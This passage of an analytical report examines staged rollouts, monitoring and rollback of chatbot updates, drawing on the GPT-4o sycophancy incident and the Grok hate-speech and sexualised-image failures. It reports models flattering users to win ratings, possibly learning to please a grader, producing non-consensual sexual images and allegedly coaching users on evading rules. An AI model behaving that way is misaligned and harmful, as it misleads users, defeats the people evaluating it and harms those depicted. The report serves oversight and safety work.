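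The indirect evidence is somewhat better. OpenAI trains its models on successful attacks, then tests them against attackers that it kept out of the training. It reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted these attackers better than earlier models did. So fixing known weaknesses can also protect against some new attacks, at least in the company's own tests. OpenAI also cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not prove that the model is reliable in other settings.

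Microsoft's stress tests of Tay and Scatter Lab's pilot of Luda show that testing can fail badly. They don't show that testing is useless, because nobody knows how many other failures the tests prevented. Jones and colleagues point out that automated searches for bad behaviour can mislead, either by finding prompts so strange that no real user would send them or by searching in the wrong place and missing what users will do.

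Fixing a flaw found in testing must prevent some of the incidents it would have caused, but there is no good estimate of $r$, the chance that a test catches a failure in time. For a random sample of $n$ ordinary requests, each with probability $p$ of triggering the failure, $r$ is $1-(1-p)^n$. For red-teaming, $r$ depends on the skill of the testers and the ingenuity of the users, and no developer has published enough data to calculate it.

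## How much does a staged rollout limit the harm?

Even thorough tests miss some failures, so many developers use a staged rollout. They give the new version to a small share of users first and widen the release only if no problem appears. This can cut the number of bad replies a hundredfold, but only if someone is checking for the kind of failure the update causes. OpenAI tried its April 2025 GPT-4o update on a small group of users before the full release, and those users liked it.

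### Stages, checks and stopping rules

A staged rollout usually starts with the developer's own staff. Volunteers who have agreed to try unfinished versions may come next, followed by a small random share of ordinary users, then a larger share, then everyone. Cloudflare, which protects websites and carries their traffic, releases its software in much this way. According to its *Code Orange* (2025), a new version first handles employees' traffic and then a growing percentage of customers' traffic, starting with the free plan. The team responsible must decide beforehand which measurements indicate success and what to do if they look bad. If a check fails, the system automatically starts restoring the old version.

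Engineers call the early release a canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* advises developers to keep the canary's figures separate from those for the rest of the service. If 5% of traffic goes to a version that fails one request in five, the failure rate for the whole service is only 1%, which can be mistaken for normal variation. Google also warns against giving everyone the new version and comparing figures from before and after, because users' behaviour changes over time. On X, for example, one news event can change what people ask Grok within an hour.

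A stopping rule can be a minimum score. Spinnaker, release software that Netflix and Google built, scores each trial out of 100, and its *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests 95 as a starting point for a pass. Relying on a single score could be dangerous for a chatbot. If the score is the percentage of 20 equally weighted checks that the new version passes, a version that fails only the hate speech check scores 95, so it passes and goes out to everyone. Severe failures need their own rule, such as stopping at the first sexualised image of a child, regardless of the other results.

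### The arithmetic of exposure

Let $N$ be the number of replies a day, $f$ the share that the new version writes, $p$ the probability that one of its replies is a failure, and $R$ the number of days between detecting the fault and reversing the update. The expected number of failures during that delay is

$$E = N \times f \times p \times R$$

Suppose a bot posts a million replies a day, a new version fails in one of every 1,000 replies, and the failures take 16 hours to stop, as Grok's did in July 2025. At full release, the new version produces about 667 failures in that time. If it writes only 1% of the replies, it produces about 7.

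More failures happen before anyone notices. If the alarm goes off at the tenth failure, the average wait is $10/(N \times f \times p)$ days.

| Share of replies from the new version | Average wait for the tenth failure | Failures in the next 16 hours | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 minutes | 667 | 677 |
| 10% | 2.4 hours | 67 | 77 |
| 1% | 1 day | 7 | 17 |
| 0.1% | 10 days | 0.7 | 11 |

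Every row includes the ten failures that set off the alarm. A smaller trial spreads these over a longer time and prevents only those that would have come after it. This helps a great deal if the developer needs 16 hours to reverse an update. It is hardly worth the trouble if the developer can do so within a minute of the alarm, since there would be about 11 failures at full release and 10 at a share of 1%.

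The long wait also means that a short trial can miss the fault. In two hours at 1%, the new version writes about 833 replies, and there is a 43% chance that none of them is a failure. In that case, the developer sees a clean trial and releases the fault to everyone. The trial would have to run for about 38 hours to have a 95% chance of reaching the tenth failure. Offline tests have the same sampling problem, but with test prompts instead of users. Common faults are much easier to catch. If one reply in 50 is bad, a 1% trial reaches its tenth failure after 72 minutes on average.

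Google uses several stages. The first is small and is meant to catch obvious trouble such as crashes, and later ones are large enough to reveal subtler problems. Some evidence suggests this works for ordinary software. According to *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, the navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. That is the company's own estimate, and the automatic counts of crashes and error messages available for ordinary software would not catch a chatbot's hateful reply.

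### Updates that skip the stages

A staged rollout protects users only from updates that go through it. In late 2025, Cloudflare staged its software updates but sent changes to its configuration, the settings that control how the software behaves, worldwide within seconds. A faulty setting caused an outage of more than two hours on 18 November, and another disrupted 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes on 5 December. Cloudflare made the December change while urgently trying to protect customers from a security hole.

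A system prompt is a chatbot's equivalent of such a setting, and a prompt edit can easily seem too small for a staged release. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that releases most of its configuration changes gradually and can reverse them automatically. The company claims that the November fault would now reach only a small percentage of traffic. This prediction is believable because monitoring software easily detects that kind of fault. Making staged release the default also matters for Grok, because whoever edited its prompt in May 2025 bypassed xAI's review.

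### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in its private chatbot, ChatGPT. Engineers test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them into one model. The training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training then makes high-scoring replies more likely.

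The April update combined changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery).

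Adding a new signal can reduce the main signal's share of the total weight even if the old weights stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal has a weight of 4 and another has a weight of 1, so the main signal makes up 80% of the total. Adding the thumbs signal with a weight of 1 cuts that share to 67%.

OpenAI then ran its usual checks. Offline evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for OpenAI to deploy a model that so clearly departed from the company's own goals. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a suitable test in 2022.

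OpenAI next ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI tested several candidates this way. One, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day.

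The staff who looked after ChatGPT's tone were less happy with HH. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they found it too eager to prolong conversations and too lavish in its praise, and they set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In its review, OpenAI acknowledges that some testers felt the model was "slightly off", but says that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts may be accurate if the concerns on Slack never reached the formal test results. The Times account comes from three employees, and if it is right, staff had identified the problem before the launch.

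OpenAI went ahead because users had liked the model. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints about absurd flattery began at once. ChatGPT told a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea "has potential". OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

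The update had passed through stages, but the last step, from a small group to everyone, took about a day. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and the A/B test over the human testers. A slower rollout might have helped, since the complaints came quickly once more people had the model, but the company would still have had to trust those complaints over its figures.

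### Why users' approval could not reveal the fault

A simple model of a user's rating makes the difficulty clearer. Let $q$ stand for how accurate and useful a reply is, $s$ for how much it flatters or agrees, and $b$ for how much users enjoy that. An A/B test compares average ratings, so it measures

$$\Delta U = \Delta q + b\,\Delta s$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the new version and the old. If usefulness falls by 2 points, flattery rises by 10 and $b$ is 0.5, the new version wins by 3 points although it is worse. A bigger test would only make that 3 more precise.

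OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people used ChatGPT. Users who enjoy flattery will improve the results on all three. OpenAI had also just trained the model on thumbs-up ratings, so the A/B test partly checked whether that training had worked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting quirks in the people who judge the replies without improving the replies.

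Averages can also hide harm to a minority of users. Most may find a flattering chatbot pleasant while a few, perhaps in a fragile state of mind, are harmed over weeks of conversation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The April update wasn't live long enough to explain them all, but a few days of ratings would never have revealed such cases.

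Another problem is that an A/B test shows only whether the new version is better or worse than the old one, and here the old one was also too sycophantic. The rollback returned users to the March version, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries call GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Google recommends using fixed limits alongside the comparison, because a comparison can miss a fault that both versions share.

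User approval might even have counted against a fix for sycophancy. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less ready to validate what users told it, and some users found it cold. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that companies should give users several months' notice before withdrawing a model they have grown attached to, unless there is a risk of catastrophe.

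xAI's release of Grok 4.1 looks like a second case. From 1 to 14 November 2025, the company sent a growing share of traffic on X, Grok's website and its apps to early builds of the model without announcing it. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that in blind comparisons the new version won 64.78% of the time. The company had also measured sycophancy, with questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the sycophancy rate rises from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 23% without. The two results don't prove that agreement won the votes, because xAI had improved other things as well, including the style. But xAI had the very measurement that OpenAI had lacked, and it released the model anyway. That makes it a judgement about acceptable risk and not an oversight.

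xAI has kept measuring. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a penalty in training for harmful tendencies, sycophancy among them, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* still has a section on it.

### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release, to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when the figures looked good, and to explain even subtle updates to users. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

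OpenAI kept the first promise in its next big release. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In a random sample from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying ones. This method improves on April's because a grader looked for sycophancy directly instead of asking whether users were pleased. However, GPT-4o was an easy model to beat. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score, and if the same grader supplied that score and the test results, GPT-5 may partly have learned to score well with that grader.

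OpenAI has also explained at least some smaller updates. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers a change made on 3 October to help ChatGPT respond to people in distress, and claims the change cut undesirable replies by 65–80%. There is little evidence of early trials by volunteers. TestingCatalog spotted unreleased versions of ChatGPT's agent in a list of "Alpha models", but they seem to have been listed by accident and soon disappeared.

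The promise to block launches is the hardest to check. The GPT-5 card gives no sycophancy score that would have stopped the release, and outsiders can't see whether a tester's concerns now outweigh good metrics. The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

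### What is harder with a public bot

Grok replies in public, so people outside a trial on X also see the new version's replies, and the old version reads them too. If X assigns 1% of accounts to the new version and 20 different people tag Grok in one thread, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them gets a reply from the new version.

Mixing the two versions in one thread can spoil the comparison as well as spread the harm. Google describes the same problem in ordinary software, where the new version's answer to one request can change the next request, which may go to the old version. If the new Grok writes something hateful and the old Grok matches its tone, the new version looks no worse than the old. Assigning each thread to a single version would help. Even a long thread would then have a 1% chance of containing any replies from the new version, though people could still quote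 them elsewhere.

Hostile users are a greater threat. If they send 1,000 requests a day and the new version fails on one in 50, they would get 20 bad replies a day at full release and an average of one every five days in a random 1% trial. But if they discover which accounts have the new version and send every request through those, they get 20 a day again, and a small $f$ no longer reduces the harm. Finding the new version is easy when replies are public. Someone who opens 100 accounts also has a 63% chance of getting at least one into a 1% trial. xAI did not announce the Grok 4.1 trial, which made the new version harder to find but meant experimenting on people who didn't know about it.

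A developer could keep accounts with a record of abuse out of the first stage, but the trial would then include too little hostile input to reveal much. Another option is to copy live requests to the new version and discard its replies, a method Google calls traffic teeing. This would test the new version on current, real threads, including hostile ones, without anyone on X seeing a bad reply. But like OpenAI's replay tests, it covers only single replies, so it can't show how the new version behaves after its own first mistake. It still seems a sensible step before any live trial of a public bot.

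### By country, by account or by function

Cloudflare stages updates partly by geography, sending them to more of its data centres as each check succeeds. Meta limited its 2022 demo of BlenderBot 3 to the United States, which worked because the bot talked to people in private. On X, a thread can include people from a dozen countries, so people in the others will see replies from a trial in one. Language and politics also differ between countries, so a trial in Japan might have missed a fault that showed up in arguments about a Texas flood.

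Staging by account or by share of traffic gives a better sample if the choice is random. Some developers instead choose first users they trust. In 2026, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a "small group of trusted partners", according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number at around 20 organisations, all approved by the US government, which had asked for the limit. In TechRadar's *OpenAI’s next ChatGPT-5.6 upgrade may be too powerful to launch*, OpenAI says this arrangement shouldn't become the norm, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them. The arrangement may well keep a powerful model away from criminals, but it would be nearly useless as a trial for a public chatbot, because 20 vetted organisations won't behave like the users of X.

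The best way to stage Grok's image editing would have been by function. X could have first allowed users to edit only their own pictures, then opened the rest later. The edit button reached the app before the web, but it did the same thing in both places, so the staggered release didn't protect anyone.

Even a random 1% trial of the full function would have given a clear warning. Grok posted about 35,000 images a day in the nine days before 31 December, when use was still low, so a 1% trial would have produced about 350 a day. At the share Bouchaud found, more than half of those would have shown people in minimal attire. A reviewer could have looked through a day's images in an hour. It is unclear whether X would have stopped the launch, given that users had already complained.

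## How fast can a bad update be detected and reversed?

A staged rollout limits how many people see a faulty update, but the fault keeps causing harm until someone notices and acts. In July 2025, xAI took about 16 hours to stop Grok's antisemitic replies. OpenAI took about three days to begin correcting GPT-4o, and X took about two weeks to put a first limit on Grok's image editing. None of these first steps was technically hard, and most of the delay came before anyone decided to take them.

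### From first failure to repair

The first failure is the first bad output after an update. The first signal is the earliest information that could have alerted the developer to the fault, such as a burst of complaints. The developer then decides to act. Containment is the point at which the bad outputs stop or fall sharply. Repair is complete when the developer has removed the fault and restored normal service.

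The table compares the three incidents. Times for July 2025 are Pacific.

| | Grok, July 2025 | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok's image editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update goes live | 7 July, about 11 PM | 24–25 April | About 24 December 2025 |
| First failure | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| First signal after launch | Morning of 8 July at the latest, hour unknown | Complaints during the first days | Complaints by 24 December |
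| Decision to act | Unknown | 27 April | Unknown |
| Containment | 8 July, about 3:13 PM | Late on 27 April, partial | 8–9 January 2026, partial; stricter on 14 January |
| Repair | Replying again by about 12 July, exact time unknown | About 29 April | Still disputed in November 2026 |
| Launch to first containment | 16 hours | About 3 days | About 15 days |

According to the xAI statement in *Groks instructies*, the company began investigating as soon as it saw the replies and disabled the bot because of "increased abusive usage". If "morning" means between 6 AM and noon, xAI left Grok running for three to nine hours after noticing the problem. It may have spent part of that time looking for the instructions responsible, though engineers can do that on a private copy with the public bot switched off. A better reason to hesitate is that switching Grok off also stops thousands of harmless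 replies an hour.

OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days before it concluded that GPT-4o wasn't behaving as intended. That delay is defensible for a change in tone, because any new model draws complaints from people who liked the old one. OpenAI first edited the prompt, then took about 24 hours to complete the full rollback because it wanted to keep the service stable. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces a 29 April post in which Altman wrote that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones.

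X was much slower. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that X's safety account first responded officially on 3 January, after nearly a week of backlash. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) The post blamed users and threatened to suspend them. X first limited the function five days later. At the average rate that Conger and colleagues found, Grok would have posted about a million sexualised images of women in those five days. Pulso's *X refuerza medidas contra deepfakes sexuales de menores en Grok* (2026) reports that X nevertheless claimed in November 2026 that it had acted immediately once people found ways to abuse the tool.

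### What can raise the alarm

An output classifier is a separate model that scores each reply or image, for example from 0 to 1 for hatefulness. The developer sets a threshold and can block or flag anything that scores above it. A classifier works within seconds, but it detects only the kinds of failure it was built to recognise, so a hate speech classifier would not have flagged GPT-4o's flattery.

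User reports catch failures that nobody planned for, but they arrive only after people have seen the output, and a coordinated group can inflate their number. xAI described feedback from X users as "a significant help" to its staff in monitoring Grok.

A developer can also have people read a random sample of replies. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a team that reads 500 a day has a 39% chance each day of seeing at least one. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare failures quickly, but it can reveal common ones that the classifier misses.

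Sudden changes in topic or tone are easier to catch, because the software only has to count. Let $x$ be the number of replies in the past hour that mention some topic, and $\mu$ the usual number. If the mentions arrive independently, the usual random variation is about $\sqrt{\mu}$, so a measure of surprise is

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\mu}}$$

Suppose Grok writes 13,000 replies an hour and usually mentions "white genocide" in ten of them. An alarm set at $z = 5$ goes off when the count for the past hour reaches 26. If a faulty prompt brings the subject into just 1% of replies, the 16 mentions beyond the usual ten take about seven minutes to accumulate. News about the subject would also set off the alarm. A better version counts only replies that raise the subject in threads where nobody else has, as Grok did in May 2025 when people asked it about baseball.

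The misuse of Grok's image editing was easy to detect. Grok's daily output of images rose about fourteenfold at the end of December. In January, according to Pulso, the Mexican newspaper El Universal monitored Grok and counted 30 to 60 users a minute asking it to put women in bikinis. If a newspaper could count these requests from outside, X could have done so too. X's head of product announced record engagement that week, so the company had seen the surge in traffic, however it explained the cause.

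Alarms also need people to respond to them. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, testified to the New York City Council in October 2026 that during his time there about 200 technical staff worked on training and developing models, and three worked on safety. Kim had a grievance against the company, which dismissed him in September 2025, the week he was due to present safety research to management, according to World Journal's *Grok易生成性化影像？*. Virginia and Oregon, which sued the companies in November 2026, also allege that xAI cut the team testing Grok's safeguards to two or three people, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States* (2026). If those numbers are right, xAI can't have had much human review around the clock.

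### Blocking, disabling and rolling back

Blocking a reply stops one output before it reaches the thread, so it is the only response that can prevent the first harmful post. Nobody has to decide at the time, because the developer chose the threshold in advance.

Disabling a function takes minutes and works even if the cause of the fault is unknown. Because faults can occur at any hour, it requires either an automatic rule or someone on call with the authority to do it. The May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt went live at about 3:15 in the morning. A developer can also disable one function and leave the rest of the bot running. For example, X could have switched off only Grok's edits to other people's photographs.

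Developers can quickly roll back a prompt or a piece of code if they have kept the earlier version ready to run. Rolling back a model can take a day, as it did with GPT-4o. A rollback also requires a good earlier version to restore. Image editing had none, and the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic.

It makes sense to contain the fault before explaining it. OpenAI roughly did so, editing the prompt on Sunday night, rolling back the update on Monday and following with a full review that Friday.

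### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a bot posts a million replies a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are correct, or about 9%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of replies is harmful, and the classifier flags a share $s$ of the harmful ones and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the share of correct flags is

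$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Harmless replies are so much more numerous that even a 1% error on them swamps the correct flags.

Automatic blocking may still be worthwhile. It would cut the number of harmful replies from 1,000 to 50 a day, but it would also block one harmless reply in 100. For a bot that mostly answers casual questions, many developers would accept that. However, people asking Grok about the Holocaust would lose more harmless answers than people asking about football, because classifiers tend to flag discussion of hatred as hatred itself. OpenAI's grader did this when it marked down translations that the company allows.

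Human review of every flag is much less attractive. At 30 seconds each, 10,940 flags a day would take 91 hours to review, enough work for eleven or twelve people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewers would find about ten harmless replies for every harmful one, which makes it hard to stay attentive. They also couldn't check every reply in time, since Grok usually answers within about a minute. Their time is better spent checking a sample of the blocks and deciding what to do about repeat offenders. A single flag has a 91% chance of being wrong, so a developer shouldn't suspend an account because of one.

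The same classifier is much better at detecting a bad update than at judging individual replies. Suppose an update raises the number of harmful replies from 1,000 to 10,000 in a million. Daily flags rise from 10,940 to 19,400. In five minutes, the developer would expect about 67 flags instead of 38, a rise of nearly five times the usual random variation. That is enough to show that something is wrong, even though half of the individual flags would still be mistaken. A smaller fault takes longer to detect. If harmful replies only double, flags rise by 9%, and the developer needs about seven hours to reach the same confidence. That estimate assumes nothing else changes in that time, but on X something usually does.

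### Measured performance

According to Pulso, X announced in November 2026 that classifiers check each image request before Grok generates anything and each result afterwards. X gave no error rates. The closest public measurement for images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose classifier had an F1 score of 95% on Grok's images in January 2026. That classifier may perform far worse in live use, even though its score makes it seem comparable to the one in the example above.

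About 65% of the Center's sample was sexualised, so relatively few images could be flagged by mistake. If its precision and recall were both 95%, about 650 of its 12,995 flags were wrong, out of roughly 7,000 images that were not sexualised, a false alarm rate of about 9%. On a million outputs with 1,000 harmful ones, the same error rates would produce about 92,700 false flags, and only 1% of all flags would be correct. In practice the false alarm rate would probably be lower, because the flood contained unusually many borderline pictures. Still, a developer can learn little from an accuracy figure without knowing the share of harmful cases in the test.

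Text monitors can also miss a lot. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.5's coding work caught 69% of borderline cases, well below the 95% in the example, though coding work is very different from arguments on X.

### How toxic are Grok's public replies?

The best available estimate is close to the example's rate of one in 1,000. Migliarini and colleagues ran Detoxify, a free program that scores text for toxicity, on Grok's replies in their @GrokSet collection from March to early October 2025. It flagged 366 replies, or 0.09%, which implies a total of about 400,000. It labelled 150 of the flagged replies obscene, 117 generally toxic, 63 insulting and 36 sexually explicit. It found no threats, severe toxicity or attacks on people's identity.

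The last zero is hard to believe, because the period includes 8 July, when Grok praised Hitler in public. There are at least three possible reasons:

- X had removed many of the worst replies before the researchers could collect them. Their search began from Grok's replies, so a deleted reply could not lead them to its thread.
- They had halved their sampling rate in July while testing the software, to about 150 conversations every six hours. The 16 hours of the incident would have yielded about 400 conversations, from a period in which Grok may have posted some 200,000 replies.
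- Detoxify had to be very sure. The threshold for an identity attack was 0.9 out of 1, and a reply that recommends Hitler for dealing with a "problem" need not contain a slur.

Migliarini and colleagues therefore call their rate a conservative lower bound. Nobody outside X knows what share $d$ of the toxic replies, if any, X removed before collection. If X removed almost none of the other replies, the true rate is roughly the measured rate divided by $1-d$. The true rate would then be 0.18% if X removed half of the toxic replies and 0.9% if it removed nine in ten.

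The 0.09% figure is a better measure of bad language than of harm. Three annotators read every flagged reply to see what had led to it, and found that Grok was rarely toxic unprompted. In one example, a user asked it to translate a message of condolence about floods in Nepal in the style of Snoop Dogg, with curse words. The annotators didn't check unflagged replies, so the study can't show how many insults or threats Detoxify missed.

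### The January 2026 restrictions

X first limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying users, on either 8 or 9 January (reports differ). This cut the number of images significantly, according to Conger and colleagues, though their counts end on 8 January. Bloomberg noted that the separate Grok app still made images for people who didn't subscribe. Requiring payment may deter some abusers because it links them to a name, but it doesn't show whether the person in a photograph has consented. Virginia alleges that subscribers could still produce the material and that the companies profited from it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* (2026).

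On 14 January, X announced a technical block on using Grok to undress real people in images (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The block applied to paying users too, and regional blocks covered places where such images are illegal, including Britain. British users received a refusal message, but The Verge found that free accounts in Britain could still make sexualised edits of real women through X's apps and websites (TechSpot, 2026).

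According to AI Forensics, the share of images from Grok's public account that showed people in minimal attire fell from 53% around the turn of the year to below 10% by 13–14 January. Even at Grok's peak rate of about 490,000 images a day, that would mean fewer than 49,000 such images a day, compared with about 200,000 sexualised images of women alone at the peak. The true number was lower because the paywall had reduced the volume. The timing also suggests that X had a filter running by the day of the announcement, and perhaps earlier, since a paywall alone has no obvious effect on the share of images that are revealing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced some images that fell just outside the wording of the rule.

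Much less had changed outside the public account. AI Forensics found that Grok's website and app made far more explicit images than the bot on X, including full nudity. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding pictures of people who appeared to be minors, which it passed to the French authorities. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports a think tank's mid-January analysis in which an overwhelming majority of users' Grok content showed nudity or sexual activity. The figure of less than 10% is much lower, most likely because the two describe different parts of the service.

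In the most systematic test, nine Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They often added that the person had not consented. From 14 to 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, including 31 in which the reporters had warned it that the person was especially vulnerable, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. On 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43.

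The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but a difference this large would turn up by chance about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Reuters could not tell whether new rules, a new model or randomness explained the drop, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*. Grok called a request inappropriate in only seven cases. Some of the other failures were generic errors or pictures of the wrong person, so the modest refusal rate may overstate how often a guardrail blocked a request. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined every identical or near-identical request. The sample is small and the reporters chose the prompts, but the comparison shows that other developers already had guardrails that could refuse such requests.

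Reports from later in 2026 suggest the repair was still incomplete. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). According to coverage that month, SpaceX put its legal risks from Grok at more than 460 million euros in a filing for its stock market launch. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection was still obtaining banned content in September. In October, World Journal reports, New York City Council speaker Julie Menin told a hearing that her team had used ordinary Grok to find sexualised images of her in under 30 seconds. A SpaceX representative replied that the company bans such images and keeps closing loopholes.

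The company added guardrails during the year. Ofcom, the British media regulator investigating X, reported in October that users of the separate Grok chatbot in Britain could no longer generate pornography. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that the two state lawsuits followed a month later. Virginia's investigators claim that Grok applied its rules inconsistently and sometimes advised users on evading them. No court has tested these claims, and the companies maintain that they tightened protections promptly. Nobody has published a repeat of the Reuters test from late 2026, so it is unclear whether the compliance rate has fallen, or by how much.

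### Images that a rollback cannot recall

A rollback changes what the bot produces next, but pictures already posted stay up until someone deletes them one by one. Of the 101 sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample, 29 were still public on 15 January, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Each sampled image represents about 231 on X, which implies that roughly 6,700 were still online a week after the paywall, with a wide margin of error. One image still online was an edit of a selfie a child had taken before school, Engadget reported.

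Deleting a post removes only X's copy. Anyone who saw it could have saved it, sent it to friends or posted it on another site, and none of those copies is linked to Grok's servers. Suppose that one viewer in 1,000 keeps a copy, and that the images averaged 147 views each, as Grok's text replies did. Viewers would then have kept about 440,000 copies of the three million images. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, but even a rate a hundred times lower would leave thousands of copies. Other platforms can match uploads against hash lists, but they can't search private phones, and most of the three million images were probably not illegal enough to be put on such a list.

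Police can sometimes trace the people who made the images, if they have enough information. American companies send reports of suspected child abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. According to IBTimes UK, Oregon alleges that fewer than 13,500 of xAI's more than 135,000 reports were usable at first, because the rest lacked basic details such as a location.

Text can also keep circulating after a rollback, as xAI learned when Grok 4 picked up its "MechaHitler" name from old posts. But an image of a real person does more damage with each new viewer, and the person can't answer it with a correction. This is a strong argument for withholding each edited photograph until a classifier has checked it, even if the classifier wrongly blocks many harmless ones, since users whose pictures are wrongly blocked can try again.

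## Does faster iteration have to weaken guardrails?

A developer who can change a live chatbot within minutes can both publish and remove a faulty update quickly. A rule that slowed every update would also slow repairs. Speed is most dangerous when failures last a long time or do irreversible harm. Guardrails may also be weak because a company prefers a permissive bot.

### Why speed might cost safety

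Testing takes time, especially human red-teaming. If a company's red-teamers have 120 hours a month, they can spend all of them on a single monthly update but only four on each of 30 daily updates. Reviewers who have approved a long run of harmless edits may also read the next one less carefully.

Frequent updates also give a developer more chances to fail. If each update independently has a 0.5% chance of causing a failure, a developer who releases one every day has an 84% chance of at least one failure in a year.

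Competition can also push developers to release sooner. Nathen Harvey leads DORA, a Google Cloud research programme on how teams build and release software. He told TechTarget that there is always pressure to move faster, "and then stability kind of comes second". Two chatbot developers might both prefer to test for another week, and both might be better off if they did, but each has a reason to release early because it may lose users if it alone waits.

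xAI launched Grok 4 about a day after it had disabled the bot on X. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted the missing documentation with Musk's own warnings about the dangers of AI. A missing report doesn't prove that xAI skipped the tests. But writing one takes staff time, which a company in a hurry may prefer to spend on the next model.

### Why speed might help

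Some failures appear only in real use, however long the developer tests. In its review of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that its tests "won't catch everything" and that real use helps it notice subtle problems, such as changes in tone. The company had also been slow to recognise how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Another month of tests based on how people used to use ChatGPT might have missed the danger to those users.

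This argument is weaker when users have already revealed the problem, as they had months before X launched its image-editing button.

Small updates are also easier to diagnose. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so the best-documented failure of this kind came from a large, infrequent update. It combined several changes, and OpenAI could conclude only that each "may have played a part" in the flattery. Releasing the changes separately would have given the company a better chance of finding which one was responsible. In July 2025, xAI similarly had to work out which of eleven instructions had made Grok hateful.

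Small steps can hide a gradual decline, however. If each of ten updates makes a chatbot 1% more flattering, and the developer investigates only when a new version is at least 3% worse than the last, all ten will pass and the chatbot will end up about 10% more flattering. To catch this, the developer has to compare each version with a fixed standard as well as with the previous version.

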